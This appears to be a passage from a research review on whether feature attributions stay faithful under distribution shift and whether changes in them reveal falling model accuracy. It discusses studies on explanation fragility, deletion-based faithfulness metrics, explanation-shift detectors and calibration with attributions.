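Much of this theory grew out of attempts to manipulate explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter its explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images. In one example, they moved the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it, and the model still classified the picture as a truck. The attacks did not significantly change the model's confidence either.

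Ghorbani and colleagues also included a baseline with no search, in which they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This is stronger evidence about ordinary shifts than the attacks are, but the measure is sensitive, and they report that the random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the heatmaps.

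*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports a similar result for handwritten digits. Random noise barely changed the probability the classifier gave its predicted class, but the explanations varied considerably. They sometimes changed dramatically for LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, and for occlusion, which covers parts of the image. Neither method uses gradients, so gradient-based explanations are not the only ones that can change before the prediction does.

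Ghorbani and colleagues explained the fragility by approximating the change in the gradient as the matrix of second derivatives times the change in the input. They noted that a linear model's gradient doesn't change, because its second derivatives are zero, and gave a weighted sum passed through one nonlinear function as the simplest fragile model. But in that model, a change in the input multiplies every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the normalised importance scores used in their experiments would stay the same. The relative scores can change only if a model has at least two weighted sums that respond differently.

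The search by Ghorbani and colleagues accepted only images that kept their predicted label, so it could not find cases where the prediction changed first. It shows that explanations can change first, but not how often they do. It also doesn't show that the explanations became unfaithful. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, so the explanation changed because the sensitivity did.

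Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a stricter condition by keeping the model's whole output approximately constant, not just the label. They tried to make the explanation match one from an unrelated image. For example, they could make the heatmap for an image of a dog match the heatmap for a cat. They attacked six explanation methods, using 100 ImageNet images for each. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

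Their theorem explains how this is possible. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way. For a smooth network, the change in the normalised gradient is at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it. The winning score stays constant along this path, so the margin doesn't limit how far the explanation can move.

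Dombrowski and colleagues also undid the manipulation without changing the model. They recovered the original heatmaps by replacing the ReLU units with smoother ones only when calculating the explanation. Averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, a method called SmoothGrad, had a similar effect. An operator could therefore delay an explanation alarm by smoothing the explanations. The smoothed heatmap describes a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions, so it may gain some of its stability by being less faithful to the model.

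Researchers still use this kind of test, but some versions let the model's behaviour change more than others. The attack in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) requires only that the winning score stay at or above the runner-up's, so a large change in the explanation may accompany a large drop in the margin between the two scores.

Curvature does not govern every kind of explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that, in a one-layer model, it affects both simple gradients and Integrated Gradients. But *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows that explanations based on attention weights behave differently. These weights usually sum to 1, and they are easier to disturb if the model can concentrate them on a few parts of the input. Training with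 a higher learning rate can reduce curvature and stabilise gradients while letting the attention weights become more concentrated and less stable. The argument about curvature also doesn't cover a chain of thought, where the reasoning can break down while the final answer stays the same.

### Explanations from retrained models

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, identify curvature, weight decay (a training penalty that keeps a model's weights small) and the size of the shift as the main influences on how much explanations change. They trained one model on the original data and another on the shifted data, then compared the two models' explanations for the same test inputs. Because they compared different models instead of following one model as its inputs shifted, their results are not evidence about whether explanations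 or predictions decline first.

In their theory, a shift in the data changes the model's parameters, and the new parameters change its gradients. They bound the first step by

parameter change ≤ √(L × D/γ) + C,

where L measures how strongly the first model responds to changes in its inputs, D is the distance between the two datasets, γ is the strength of weight decay and C is a small constant. Quadrupling the distance between the datasets therefore doubles the main term. For the second step, they derive an upper limit on how strongly the gradients of a network with one hidden layer respond, on average, to new parameters. Smoother units reduce this limit.

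In one experiment, Meyer and colleagues used World Health Organization data to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. They trained a first model on data from before 2012, then either fine-tuned it on the full dataset or trained a new model from scratch. With fine-tuning, the average gradient change fell from 0.201 without weight decay to 0.122 with a weight decay of 0.001 and 0.010 with a weight decay of 0.01. At a weight decay of 0.001, replacing ReLU with a smoother unit lowered the change from 0.122 to 0.070. Training from scratch with ReLU gave 0.150.

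Weight decay also tends to make the gradients smaller, which may explain part of the fall to 0.010. But the trend held even when Meyer and colleagues compared only the top five features and whether their signs matched, a measure that ignores the overall size of the gradients. Agreement also depended on the explanation method. On loan data with added noise, the original and retrained models shared on average 51% of their top three features, with matching signs, under simple gradients and 94% under SmoothGrad.

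These findings are useful to a lender that has told an applicant to raise their income and wants the advice to remain valid after the next model update. They don't show whether the old model's explanations would have changed before its accuracy fell. To test that, Meyer and colleagues would have needed to keep the old model fixed, run it on increasingly shifted inputs and track both its explanations and its accuracy.

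Retraining can also make a concept shift visible in the explanations. In the lending example, a model trained on recent repayments would learn the new threshold of 40,000, and explanations of its decisions could change. But the lender would need those repayment records first, and they would already show the old model's mistakes.

No general rule determines whether explanations or predictions change first, even for feature attributions. Gradients tend to change first when the model has high curvature and wide margins, while predictions tend to change first when the model is steep and nearly linear. Under concept shift, accuracy can fall without any change in gradients or predictions. A claim that explanations degrade first therefore has to specify the model, the shift and the explanation method, and be supported by measurements.

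## Do feature attributions still describe the model on unfamiliar inputs?

An attribution can change completely and still describe the model accurately. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) gives the example of a product review that reads "Work great and sound good". Attributions for a model trained on musical instrument reviews put the most weight on "sound good", while those for a model trained on grocery reviews put it on "Work great". Both may be faithful, since grocery reviews rarely mention sound. Researchers check faithfulness by removing words and seeing how the model's output changes.

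### Keeping and deleting the top words

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two usual measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in 2020, and Sarpong and Commey still list both in their 2026 taxonomy. Sufficiency measures how much of a prediction remains when the model is given only the top-ranked words. Comprehensiveness measures how much of it is lost when those words are deleted.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that the review "The acting is wonderful" is positive, and an attribution method ranks "wonderful" first. The model is 82% confident when it sees only "wonderful", 60% when it sees only "The acting is", and 50% when it sees a blank input. In the version that Chrysostomou and Aletras use,

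sufficiency = (p_keep − p_blank) / (p_full − p_blank) = 0.32/0.40 = 0.80

comprehensiveness = (p_full − p_delete) / (p_full − p_blank) = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75

Each p is the model's confidence in the class it predicted from the full text, and any rise above p_full counts as no change. Higher is better for both, although some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency. Neither formula uses the correct answer, so an attribution can score perfectly on a wrong prediction.

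### Reviews from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned a separate BERT model, a small language model, on each of six review datasets. Three datasets label reviews as positive or negative: SST (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Yelp (restaurant reviews). The other three add a neutral label and contain Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They tested each model on its own dataset and on the other two in its group, for a total of 6 in-domain and 12 out-of-domain tests.

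They compared five attribution methods:

- attention, the weight the model gives each word when combining information
- scaled attention, which multiplies those weights by their gradients
- input times gradient
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one
- DeepLift, which compares the model's activations with those for a blank input

The researchers averaged each method's scores from keeping or deleting the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They used a random ranking of the words as the baseline.

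They expected faithfulness to drop on out-of-domain data, as accuracy does. The table gives comprehensiveness and F1 for four of the models, each tested on its own domain and one other.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Random | Integrated Gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 90.1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 91.1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
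| IMDB | Yelp | 91.0 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Music | Music | 70.6 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Music | Instruments | 61.2 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Groceries | Groceries | 70.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Groceries | Music | 59.5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

F1 fell in all 12 out-of-domain tests, though by only 0.1 points from IMDB to Yelp. Across the five attribution methods, comprehensiveness was higher out of domain in 41 of 60 comparisons, while sufficiency was higher in only 21. The surprising increase is therefore mostly in comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of deleting the tokens ranked most important.

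Comprehensiveness also rose for the random ranking, in 10 of the 12 tests. A random ranking contains no information about the model, so its explanations can't have improved. Subtracting the random ranking's score removes much of the apparent gain. Integrated Gradients scored higher out of domain in 8 tests, but its lead over the random ranking grew in only 3.

The random ranking sometimes scored higher than attribution methods. When the model trained on instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, random deletion scored 0.27, compared with 0.22 for attention and 0.25 for DeepLift. Distribution shift isn't the only cause, because DeepLift also scored below random in-domain on the music and grocery reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method out of domain only if it beats the random baseline.

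Scaled attention still described the model on unfamiliar inputs, scoring highest on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all 18 tests. But its lead over random did not follow the model's accuracy. From IMDB to Yelp, F1 barely moved, but the lead shrank from 0.32 to 0.24 in comprehensiveness and from 0.23 to 0.13 in sufficiency. From groceries to music, F1 fell by 10.7 points, while the comprehensiveness lead stayed at 0.22 and the sufficiency lead grew from 0.21 to 0.23. Across the 12 jumps between domains, each lead grew in 6 and shrank in 5. Single jumps can't show whether F1 or the lead would fall first under a gradual shift, but these results show that either can fall without the other.

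Scaled attention performed less consistently on a different test, in which Chrysostomou and Aletras trained new classifiers using only the words each method had selected. With Yelp as the training domain and SST as the test domain, scaled attention had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the five methods, but its words produced the worst classifier, with an F1 of 59.3. The other four methods' classifiers scored between 67.2 and 69.8.

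### Why can the score rise when the explanation is no better?

Deleting words adds a second distribution shift. If a model trained on film reviews is tested on restaurant reviews, a restaurant review with half its words missing resembles neither the training data nor ordinary restaurant reviews. The model's confidence may drop sharply because the text is strange, regardless of which words were deleted.

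*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To "delete" the word, the experimenter replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model has learned nothing about this symbol, so its output for it depends largely on its random starting weights and other training settings. Every word's importance is then measured against this more or less arbitrary output.

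Subtracting the random score helps because random deletion also produces strange texts, but the correction is only partial. Deleting the sentiment words from a review leaves a different kind of fragment from deleting words at random, and one kind may be less like the model's training data than the other.

The range of possible scores also differs between inputs and models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models. Each outputs a weighted sum of four features, which equals 1 in this example. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second, and the correct attributions are these weights. Deleting the features one at a time, most important first, lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but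 the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features.

If unfamiliar reviews lead a classifier to rely on fewer words, comprehensiveness could rise in the same way. Chrysostomou and Aletras's adjustment for a blank input does not remove this effect, and Edin and colleagues list that study among those whose conclusions may be misleading. They propose searching for the best and worst possible orderings of the words in each text and rescaling the score between those two extremes. In their experiments, this often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but seldom changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model. Scaled attention's first-place ranking is therefore more reliable than any comparison of its scores across domains.

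Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a more extreme way to change a faithfulness score without changing the explanation. They added a detector that recognises texts with missing words and sets the model's confidence to whatever gives a good score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. Ordinary models don't contain such a detector, but the experiment shows that two models can agree on every real review and every explanation and still get very different faithfulness scores.

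### Making the damaged inputs familiar

One remedy is to train the model on masked texts from the start. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label and most of its words masked at random. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Faithfulness scores often got worse in the tests by Hase and colleagues. One of their methods tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. Its comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 on a 100-point scale on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They conclude that the original scores were partly an effect of unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find deletions that push confidence to an extreme. The effect varies by method, though. Integrated Gradients improved from 34.0 to 43.2 on SNLI, where the model judges whether one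 sentence follows from another.

This training produces a different model, so it can't establish whether explanations of an already deployed model are faithful. Hsia and colleagues also object that making masked texts familiar does not by itself show that the resulting score measures faithfulness. In a distribution-shift experiment, training on masked film reviews may make them familiar to the model, but masked restaurant reviews are still new. Training on those as well would remove the shift being studied.

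In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed another remedy, called remove-and-retrain. They delete the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. If the deleted pixels were important, the new model should do badly.

In their random-deletion check, an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% after they replaced 90% of the pixels at random with the average colour. A model retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original model could not use it because the images were unfamiliar. Under remove-and-retrain, simple gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random deletion, although both had seemed to work without retraining.

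Hase and colleagues dispute part of the reasoning. For one fixed model, they argue, there is no doubt about why confidence fell: the experimenter replaced the features. Their own objection is that the size of the fall depends on accidents of training. There are also problems with the test itself:

- The retrained model is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions about the new model might not hold for the original.
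- If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may hold until all of them are gone, even when the original model used only one.
- The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained model can learn to read the answer from the mask.
- The test rewards blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a heatmap improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model.

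Song and colleagues also deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, choosing the pixels at random and without reference to the model. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. Other deletion tests for images are no more reliable. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), they often disagree on how to rank attribution methods, and a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM can score higher than leading methods.

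Remove-and-retrain is especially unsuitable for measuring faithfulness under shift, because it retrains the model on the new domain when the question is how the original model responds to that domain. Chrysostomou and Aletras left it out for this reason.

### Shifts over time

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, ran a similar experiment in which the test texts differed by date instead of domain. They trained BERT on older texts for six tasks, then tested it on texts from the same years and from two later periods. They divided each faithfulness score by the score of a random baseline, so 1 means no better than random. The table gives the results for scaled attention on three of the tasks.

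| Task | F1, same years | F1, latest period | Comprehensiveness ratio, same years | Comprehensiveness ratio, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.1 | 85.5 | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| Music reviews | 69.3 | 58.2 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Misinformation | 71.1 | 73.5 | 2.85 | 1.06 |

On news topics, accuracy fell and the faithfulness ratio rose slightly. On music reviews, accuracy (F1) fell by 16%, while the amount by which the ratio exceeded 1 fell by 11%.

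The misinformation task looks like a clear case of explanations failing even though accuracy did not fall. None of the eight attribution methods Zhao and colleagues tested had a comprehensiveness ratio above 1.18 in the latest period, and the ratio for scaled attention had already dropped to 0.99 in the period before.

Another of their tests suggests the opposite. They gave a second classifier only the words that scaled attention selected and checked whether it could reproduce the first model's predictions. On the misinformation task it did so almost perfectly in all three periods, so the selected words still carried enough information to predict the output. This doesn't prove that the first model used those words, since the choice of words can itself reveal the prediction. The ratio is not conclusive either, because it would also fall towards 1 if the model became so fragile on new texts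 that deleting almost any words changed its output. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness, even without a shift.

### Evidence from newer models

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure whether input attributions stay faithful under distribution shift in current language or vision models. Ozechi's fraud experiment measured faithfulness under drift, but on tables of transactions. The closest work on language models is *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It covers sparse autoencoders and related tools, which learn a "dictionary" of directions from a model's activations and describe each new activation as a combination of a few of them. Lim, Kim and colleagues write that the faithfulness of these explainers under distribution shift has had little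 systematic attention.

Lim and colleagues argue that a shift, such as a change of language, rotates the main directions in which the activations vary, while the dictionary still points along the old ones. They prove that the resulting misalignment is at most

(2/γ) × (change in the activations' second moments),

where the second moments record how strongly the activations vary in each direction and γ measures how clearly the main directions stood out in the original data. This assumes that the dictionary matched those directions to begin with. The formula gives an upper limit, so a large shift may still do little harm.

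Realigning the dictionary with unlabelled data from the new distribution restored faithfulness at least as well as retraining did. The language model stayed fixed, which suggests that much of the loss of faithfulness came from the explanation tool. Input attributions have no trained dictionary that can go out of date in this way, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares attributions in a current vision-language model between questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. One test restores the input piece by piece, starting with the parts ranked highest, and gives a higher score if the model's answer recovers quickly. On a benchmark of questions about images, the best method scored 0.603 for correct answers and 0.591 for wrong ones, and another method, ReAGent, scored slightly higher on the wrong answers. This suggests that attributions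 can describe a model's mistakes about as faithfully as its correct answers, though the comparison does not test distribution shift.

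## Can changes in attributions reveal falling accuracy without labels?

A faithful attribution shows what a model relied on, but the model may still be wrong. To use attributions as an alarm, an operator needs a way to infer a change in accuracy from a change in attributions, usually before the correct answers arrive. Mougan and colleagues built a detector for changes in attributions, but they changed their answer on whether it also reveals changes in accuracy between versions of their paper.

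### The explanation-shift detector

Suppose a lender has a model that predicts whether applicants will repay, and wants to compare 2,000 new applicants with 2,000 earlier ones. The detector works in four steps:

1. Compute the Shapley values for the earlier applicants, which gives a list of feature scores for each one. These applicants must not come from the training data, because a model may treat examples it has memorised differently.
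2. Use the same model to compute the Shapley values for the new applicants.
3. Label the earlier lists 0 and the new lists 1, and train a second classifier on half of them to tell the two groups apart.
4. Measure the second classifier's AUROC on the other half.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets of explanations apart. The closer it is to 1, the larger the explanation shift. The lender can look at the classifier's weights to see which features' scores changed most. None of these steps uses labels for the new applicants.

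The same procedure could compare inputs or predictions instead of Shapley values. But a test on inputs can raise an alarm when a feature the model ignores shifts. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature unrelated to the correct answer, and neither the predictions nor the attributions changed. A test on predictions misses changes whose effects on them cancel out.

Mougan and colleagues compared how closely the scores of several tests followed the size of a shift as it gradually increased. In a synthetic experiment, they introduced a growing correlation between two features. In an experiment on US census data, they trained income classifiers on white Americans and then mixed in a growing share of people from another racial group. The table gives the correlation between each test's score and the size of the shift. The income columns are for two models, gradient-boosted decision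 trees and a logistic regression.

| Test | Synthetic data | Income, boosted trees | Income, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, second classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shapley values, feature ranking | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Predictions, second classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Predictions, statistical distance | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, second classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
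| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The explanation-shift detector is the only test that does well in all three columns, although the distance between predictions comes close. Comparing feature rankings, as Amazon's monitoring service does, works much worse. On the income data, the simplest input test does as well as the detector.

In the synthetic data, the correct answer was x₁x₂ + x₃, and the shift raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to ρ. Neither feature's own distribution changed, so testing one feature at a time could not detect the shift. If the model has learned the formula and the features have mean 0 and variance 1, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are both x₁x₂/2, and their average rises from 0 to ρ/2. The average prediction also rises, from 0 to ρ, but x₃ adds noise to the predictions and not to these Shapley values. Relative to its spread, the change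 is about 1.4 times as large in the Shapley values as in the predictions, which probably explains the detector's small advantage over the tests on predictions.

A high correlation between a test's AUROC and the size of the shift does not mean that the test is sensitive. If the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.51 in a straight line as the shift grew, the correlation would be 1. The AUROC also depends on the choice of models. Mougan and colleagues tried 42 pairings of an income model with a second classifier on the same kind of shift in income data, and the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. An operator therefore can't reuse one system's alarm threshold on another.

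In a more realistic test, they trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied the detector to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. California in 2018 differed least from the reference data, and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of attributions for place of birth. This helps to identify what has changed, but the experiment ranks the places by explanation shift, not by how much accuracy the model lost in each. The correlations in the table also concern the size of the shift.

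### Why the claim about accuracy became narrower

In the first version, a 2022 workshop paper, Mougan and colleagues called explanation shift "a more suitable indicator to detect and quantify decay of predictive performance". But the main experiments compared distributions in synthetic data and did not measure how much accuracy a model lost. One appeared to detect a concept shift, but only because the researchers trained a second model on the new labels and compared its Shapley values with the first model's, which an operator without labels could not do.

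By 2023, Mougan and colleagues had narrowed the claim to detecting "out-of-distribution model behaviour". They also acknowledged earlier proofs that no method can predict degradation from unlabelled data without further assumptions. In the 2025 journal version, they state that their method can't detect concept shift and is "not able to predict the degradation of prediction performance under distribution shifts".

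The narrower claim is right, because the detector's score depends only on the model and its inputs, while accuracy also depends on the correct answers. In the earlier crop example, the Shapley values change when the fields get 20 litres of water a day, and the detector goes off. The model is badly wrong if the crop drowns, but still right if it is a crop that keeps growing at the same rate. The Shapley values are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could reveal which had happened.

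The AUROC can also be at its maximum when accuracy hasn't changed. In the earlier example of a model that adds two numbers whose ranges swap, the first number's Shapley values lie between −0.5 and 0.5 on the reference data and between 0.5 and 1.5 on the new data. A classifier can separate these perfectly, so the AUROC is 1, although every sum is still correct. Under a pure concept shift, the AUROC stays at 0.5 however much accuracy falls.

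The detector can therefore only show an operator that the model is handling its inputs differently and which features are involved. Mougan Navarro gives attributions a similar role in the part of the thesis on deteriorating models, using uncertainty estimates as a proxy for lost performance and attributions to explain where the uncertainty comes from.

In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) tested whether the features whose attributions change most are the ones through which a shift causes errors. Using four image datasets and eight kinds of corruption, they undid the corruption in selected groups of pixels and checked whether the classifier recovered more when the attributions of those pixels had changed more. The correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.32, and it was below 0.1 in 24 of the 32 combinations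 of dataset and corruption. A large change in a pixel's attribution was therefore poor evidence that the corruption of that pixel was causing errors.

Decker and colleagues' own method did better, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.82, because it makes an extra assumption. It matches each new image with a similar one from the labelled reference data and assumes that both have the same correct answer. It uses that answer to estimate the model's loss, then uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in loss among the shifted features.

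They also prove that if the shift changes the probabilities of the correct answers by at most ε, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, for example, the estimate is off by at most 0.10. The assumption is reasonable for dirt on a camera lens, which doesn't change what is in the picture, but not for concept shift.

A variant of the method replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is, so it doesn't need to guess the correct answers. It beat the change in attributions in 29 of the 32 combinations. Shapley values that explain a change in uncertainty are therefore more informative about lost performance than changes in the Shapley values that explain the predictions. This suggests that the problem is more what the Shapley values explain than the use of Shapley values itself.

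Decker and colleagues found something similar with sound. They trained a classifier of spoken digits on only male voices, then tested it on groups that were 0%, 50% and 100% women. As the share of women rose, their method gave more weight to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices, but the change in ordinary attributions did not respond to the rising share.

Some detectors look for abnormal attributions in a single image instead of comparing two datasets. *GAIA* (2023) runs an image through a fixed classifier, uses gradients to trace each class's score back to the network's internal feature maps, and combines the abnormalities into one number. A high number marks the image as out-of-distribution. If the image belongs to an unseen class, like the fox in the earlier example, the detector also catches an error. But a slightly noisy photograph of a dog may be out-of-distribution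 and still be classified correctly, so whether the number also tracks errors under covariate shift needs a separate test. In the earlier chest X-ray study, adding heatmaps to confidence barely improved error detection.

### Do attributions help when a few labels are available?

If unlabelled attributions can't establish accuracy, it may help to combine them with prior knowledge or a few labels. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) asked whether attributions on only ten examples of unfamiliar text could show which of two models would do better on that kind of text, when both had similar accuracy on familiar text.

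One of the tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model may have learned the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word in the first. This fails for "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor", which doesn't imply "The manager knew the athlete". Singhal and colleagues added up each model's attributions on the words the two sentences share and predicted that the model with the higher total would do worse. In this example, the totals for three models were 0.31, 0.25 and −0.04, which correctly ordered them from worst to best. Only the third model answered correctly, so the answers alone could not rank the other two.

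The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly in three tests. Guessing would give about 50%. The attribution column shows the result for the best attribution measure in each test.

| Test | Accuracy on 10 labelled examples | Attributions | Model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% | 9.2% |
| Second sentence copied from the first | 90.6% | 91.3% | 40.4% |
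| Second sentence is a clause of the first | 81.6% | 87.1% | 52.8% |

Attributions did better each time, but by only 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points. Singhal and colleagues call accuracy on a few examples a surprisingly strong baseline. Confidence did no better than guessing on two of the tests, and on the paraphrases the more confident model was nearly always worse.

Attributions helped most in ranking two models when both were very accurate. In a synthetic test, one pair had accuracies of 95% and 98%. Accuracy on ten examples ranked this pair correctly 58% of the time, while an attribution measure did so every time. Counting correct answers often produces a tie because, if errors are independent, both models will get all ten examples right about half the time.

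These measures don't use the correct answers, but they require someone to know which shortcut to look for. The total for shared words ranked 91.3% of pairs correctly on the test it was designed for, but only 60.5% on the paraphrases. Most of the models were also easier to compare because Singhal and colleagues had fine-tuned copies of the same model on different amounts of the new data, which directly changed how much each copy relied on the shortcut.

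For models with different architectures, some attribution measures ranked a given pair the same way almost every time, whichever examples were used, but the ranking was often wrong. On the paraphrases, one measure was right at least 99.8% of the time for two pairs of models and 0% of the time for two others. Attributions clearly differed between models, but the differences didn't reliably show which model would perform better. These experiments also compare several models on one shifted dataset, so they don't show whether attributions would reveal a fall in a single model's accuracy.

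In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) used attributions to judge individual answers instead. They applied a model to a new domain and labelled 500 of its answers there as right or wrong. For each answer, they added up the attributions by word type and position, such as those for all the proper nouns in the question. They then trained a separate classifier, called a calibrator, to predict from these totals whether the answer was right.

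They tested question-answering models on three new datasets and a sentence-comparison model on two. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the model was right. The middle column matters because its calibrator had the same 500 labels and the same information about the text as the one that used attributions, but no attributions.

| New dataset | Model's own confidence | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with attributions |
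|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv (misleading sentence added) | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| TriviaQA (questions on web text) | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several steps) | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

Attributions added 6.7 points on SQuAD-Adv and between 0.8 and 1.8 points elsewhere. SQuAD-Adv is an unusual shift, because its makers added a sentence with a tempting wrong answer to every passage. There, the quarter of answers that the calibrator rated most likely to be correct had an average F1 of 92.3, compared with 82.9 without attributions. On QNLI and MRPC, most of the improvement over confidence came from the labels and the text features. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so a calibrator that learns when the model is wrong is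 in effect learning the task itself.

A calibrator trained on one new dataset did not always work on another. One trained on SQuAD-Adv did worse than the model's own confidence on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, although calibrators trained on either of those two beat confidence on the other by about one point. The link between attributions and errors therefore depended on the shift, and an operator facing a new shift would probably need new labels to learn the link. Those labels may be better used to fine-tune the model itself. When Ye and Durrett fine-tuned the original model on the same 500 examples, it beat the calibrator on four of the five datasets, though fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights.

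The method also takes a lot of computation, because it runs the model on many altered copies of each input. *CATfOOD* (2023) also notes that Ye and Durrett tested only attribution methods that treat the model as a black box, and that adding up scores by type of word ignores what the words mean. It extends the approach to attention and gradients, and adds features that represent the meaning of the highest-scoring words.

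### Do attributions settle before accuracy during fine-tuning?

Attributions can also change because the model changes. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked them while fine-tuning two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to classify text. The inputs stayed fixed, so the study does not test distribution shift, but it addresses the related question of whether the evidence a model relies on settles before its validation accuracy does. If so, a developer could use attributions to decide when to stop training.

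Dhayalkar computed attributions for the same 500 validation examples after each of five epochs, or passes through the training data. The drift D at each epoch is 1 minus the rank correlation between the new attributions and those from the previous epoch, averaged over the examples. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch t for which

(Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ median of D₂, D₃, D₄ and D₅.

Attributions became stable at epoch 3 in every run, for both models and both datasets. Accuracy peaked later, but its peak was only 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than at epoch 3. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions become stable by the time accuracy levels off, or before.

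However, the formula gives epoch 3 for any drift that falls steadily. With four falling values, the median is the average of the middle two, D₃ and D₄, which is what the formula computes at epoch 3. At epoch 2 the average includes the larger D₂, so it is always above the median. If the drifts are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the median is 0.25 and the point is epoch 3. If they are 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37, the point is still epoch 3, even though the attributions have hardly settled.

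The agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that attributions settle early. If accuracy changed less with each epoch, the same rule would put its stabilisation point at epoch 3 too. A fair comparison would need more epochs and a fixed threshold for each measure, such as the drift between two models that differ only in their random seed.

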